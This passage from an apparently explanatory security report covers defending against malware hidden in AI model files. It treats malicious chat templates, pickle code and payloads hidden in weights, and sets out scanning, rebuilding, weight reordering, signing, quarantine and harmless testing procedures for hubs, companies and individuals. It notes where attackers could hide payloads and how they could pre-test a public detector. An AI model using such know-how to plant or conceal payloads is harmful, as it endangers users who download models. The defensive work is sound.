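or about 30 days. A hundred streams could finish in about seven hours, so a large hub could afford to read everything once. This total leaves out models in other formats.

Structural checks read far less data. A scanning script listed on Ecosyste.ms requests only the part of each GGUF file that contains the header and chat template. Düzgün's scan examined 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup. The table uses a high estimate of 10 MB per template, since many templates are in small separate files.

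| Task | Data read | Data written | Time on one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking headers and templates | 6 TB | almost none | 1.6 hours |
| Testing every weight | 2,560 TB | almost none | 30 days |
| Disarming every model | 2,560 TB | 2,560 TB | 30–60 days |

Disarming takes about 30 days if the program can read and write at full speed at the same time, and 60 if it cannot. The hub then has to store a second copy of every model. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, that would add about $51,000 to its monthly costs.

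The work also never ends, because publishers keep changing their models. By April 2025, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) had counted 4.47 million versions in 1.41 million repositories, about three per repository.

A hub could avoid most of this burden by rebuilding files itself and leaving receivers to reorder the weights. Many GGUF models are quantised, which makes them awkward to reorder anyway. Reordering is also safer when a company does it privately, using a secret random order, because anyone can work out the order of a public copy by comparing it with the original.

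For one company, the computing cost is small. Staff time matters more because someone has to maintain the tool and extend it to new model architectures.

### Trust in the detector or the tool

Anyone who relies on a detector has to trust its training data and its threshold. A threshold that suits one kind of model may produce many more misses or false alarms on another. The user also has to assume that real payloads resemble those in the training set, which nobody can test in advance. If the detector is public, attackers can check whether it flags their model before they upload it.

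Someone who disarms models has to trust the tool and know which weights it covers. Disarming is easier to check than detection because the receiver can compare the model before and after. Publishing the tool's code does not reveal the random order it will choose for a particular model, but it does reveal any weights the tool leaves in place, where an attacker could hide malware.

### Signatures and evidence after disarming

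Disarming a model changes the file, so the publisher's signature no longer matches it. The receiver should therefore verify that signature first, then disarm the model and sign the result with their own key. The new signature shows that the file came from the receiver's process and has not changed since, but not that the original publisher approved it.

The key should never be on the machine that opens suspicious models. Along with the signature, the receiver should keep a record of:

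- the source, version and hash of the original
- the result of checking the publisher's signature
- the name, version and settings of the disarming tool
- the hash of the new file and the test results.

If the tool chose a random order, the receiver can also save the random seed. An auditor could then repeat the reordering and confirm that the new file came from the original. But anyone who has the seed can undo the reordering, so it needs the same protection as a password. A receiver who doesn't expect an audit should delete the seed.

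Disarming also destroys evidence. After an attack becomes public, companies often search their systems for the hashes of the malicious files. A disarmed copy has a different hash, so a company that kept only the disarmed version could not tell whether it had received one of those files unless it had recorded the original's hash. An investigator may also need the payload itself, for example to find out which passwords it was designed to steal.

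The receiver should therefore quarantine the original in encrypted storage that only a few people can open and no model-loading program can reach. A company can delete clean-looking originals after a fixed period, such as a year, but should keep their hashes.

Advice differs on what to do with a model confirmed to contain malware. ThreatRoundup tells people who downloaded one of the five Malspark models to delete it. Cornelißen advises companies to take the file out of use and delete nothing until they know whether they need it as evidence. Deletion makes sense for someone at home, but a company may have to explain to customers or a regulator what happened.

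### A procedure for a hub

A hub handles too many models to investigate them all by hand, and it cannot know how each user will run them. It should:

1. Check every file in each new version for known malware, harmful pickle instructions, leftover bytes, and suspicious templates and scripts.
2. Label a file "not checked" if a check fails to run. One GGUF checker on PyPI marks the result "partial" in such cases.
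3. Verify signatures and show who signed each model.
4. Hold back files with strong signs of an attack until someone has reviewed them, starting with those from new accounts.
5. Offer a rebuilt copy of files from unknown publishers, signed by the hub, and keep the original separately.
6. Use weight steganalysis only on models that another check has flagged, and never remove a model on that evidence alone.
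7. Offer users a tested reordering tool for common architectures.
8. After confirming an attack, disable the model, preserve a copy, warn the people who downloaded it, and send the hashes to other hubs.

Sending hashes to other hubs could have helped in the Malspark case. Cornelißen found one of the models still on Ollama, and its hash matched that of a malicious file from Hugging Face.

### A procedure for a company

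A company can choose its sources and decide how its models will run. It should:

1. Follow a link to the model from the developer's official website, because anyone can use a famous name in a repository title.
2. Download the files to an isolated machine, record the version and hashes, and put a copy in quarantine.
3. Verify the publisher's signature, or compare the hashes with ones from a trusted source.
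4. Run the file checks, and reject the model if any check fails or cannot run.
5. Rebuild the file, using a template from a trusted source. If a trusted publisher signed the model, the company can keep the file unchanged instead.
6. Decide whether to alter the weights. This is worth doing if the model comes from an untrusted source and will run on an isolated network or go to customers. A company worried about insiders should also do it to models that leave the organisation.
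7. Reorder the full-precision weights if the tool supports the architecture, and only then quantise them. If the tool does not support it, choose another model or accept the risk in writing.
8. Test the result, sign it and add it to an internal registry.
9. Let staff load models only from that registry, in isolation from passwords and other sensitive data.
10. Repeat the process for every new version.

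ThreatRoundup likewise recommends scanning models before they reach a developer's laptop or the internal registry. If a developer has already opened a malicious file, disarming it later will not undo any harm it caused.

### A procedure for an individual

Most people who run models at home do not need to alter the weights, because a careful choice of source and format removes most of the risk. They should:

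1. Download from the original developer, and use the official GGUF version if there is one.
2. Choose GGUF or safetensors over pickle, and refuse any model that has to run its own code.
3. Read the hub's warnings, but do not treat a missing warning or a high download count as proof of safety.
4. Check the template and the end of the file with a scanner, or use the original developer's template.
5. Run the model without access to passwords or important files. ThreatRoundup suggests a disposable virtual machine for any AI agent that can run commands.
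6. Never paste a command from a model into a terminal without understanding exactly what it does.

Someone who needs a fine-tuned model from a stranger can add a rebuild. Reordering is worthwhile mainly for people who already have a tested tool.

### Testing the tool with harmless data

A receiver should test a disarming tool before relying on it, and again after every update. None of these tests requires malware.

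The usual harmless sample for testing a scanner is EICAR, a short text file that antivirus companies have agreed to treat as malware. The example reports in Hugging Face's documentation come from a test repository named after it. A scanner that doesn't flag the file is probably switched off or misconfigured. Flagging it shows that the alarm and quarantine systems work, but is weak evidence of how well the scanner would find real malware.

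You can test a rebuilding tool by putting a different line of random text in each part of a sample file that the tool should clean, such as the description, the template and the space after the last tensor. None of the lines should appear in the rebuilt file.

A reordering tool needs a test that checks every position. A tester can build a dummy model with tables the same size as the real ones, fill each position with a number that identifies it, run the tool, and count the numbers that haven't moved. If the tool uses derangements and covers the whole model, the count should be zero in every large table. 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to about 16.8 million, so tables with more weights than that need 64-bit numbers.

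One way to test a tool that overwrites low bits is to run it, with the same random seed, on two copies of a model that differ only in the bits the tool should replace. If the results are identical, nothing from those bits has survived.

A receiver can also hide a harmless picture in a model and try to recover it after disarming, as Wood and Stringer did. The receiver first needs to confirm that they can recover the picture from the untreated model, because otherwise a faulty test would look like successful disarming.

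A single success with a random method proves little. If a payload survives 12.5% of the time, as Wood and Stringer calculate for NeuPerm with eight attention groups, one test has an 87.5% chance of missing the problem. The chance of missing it in *n* independent tests is

0.875^*n*,

which falls below 5% after 23 tests. A failure rate of 1% would take about 300 tests to find with the same confidence.

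The receiver should therefore also check each real model after reordering it. In every large table, every row and column should differ from the one in the same place in the original. Sorting all the values in a table should give the same list before and after, because reordering only moves weights. If the lists differ, the tool has changed, lost or added weights.

### Testing quality before and after

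The most sensitive test of a reordered language model is to compare it with the original in 32-bit arithmetic. When Wood and Stringer did this with TinyLlama, the two versions' scores for possible next tokens never differed by more than 0.0007. A receiver could start with a limit of 0.001 and adjust it for other models. In bfloat16, the scores differed by as much as 2.6, which is enough to hide a small mistake in the reordering tool.

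The receiver should then test the model in the number format it will use. For reordering in bfloat16, agreement with the original model on the most likely token should be roughly 97% to 99%. These figures come from only a few models, so a slightly lower result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove failure.

Finally, the model should do its intended job on examples that the receiver has chosen in advance. The number of examples determines how small a loss the test can reveal. If the two versions differ in whether they answer correctly on a share *q* of *n* examples, the typical chance error in the difference between their accuracies is about

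√(*q*/*n*).

If *q* is 2%, the error is about 0.6 percentage points with 500 examples and 0.14 points with 10,000. A medical classifier may need the larger test, while a few hundred examples may be enough for a chatbot that drafts emails.

The original and disarmed versions of a model must run on the same examples with the same software and settings, to avoid a doubtful baseline like the one Dubin reported for VGG19.

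A model that still works well after disarming may still contain the payload, because a tool that did nothing would also preserve the model's quality. The table lists signs that something has gone wrong.

| Sign | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The new file has the same hash as the original | The tool changed nothing |
| Test data is still readable | The tool does not cover that part of the model |
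| The test data was unreadable before disarming | The test itself is faulty |
| The tool skipped a large table or did not recognise the architecture | Part of the model is still in its original state |
| A reordered model gives clearly different answers in 32 bits | The tool reordered one layer without adjusting another |
| Accuracy falls sharply after overwriting or rounding | The tool changed too many bits or used too large a rounding step |
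| The new file has unexplained leftover bytes | The rebuild copied or added stray data |

If any of these signs appears, the receiver should keep the model out of the registry, correct the problem and start again from the quarantined original. Treating the faulty copy a second time could hide the error or damage the model further.
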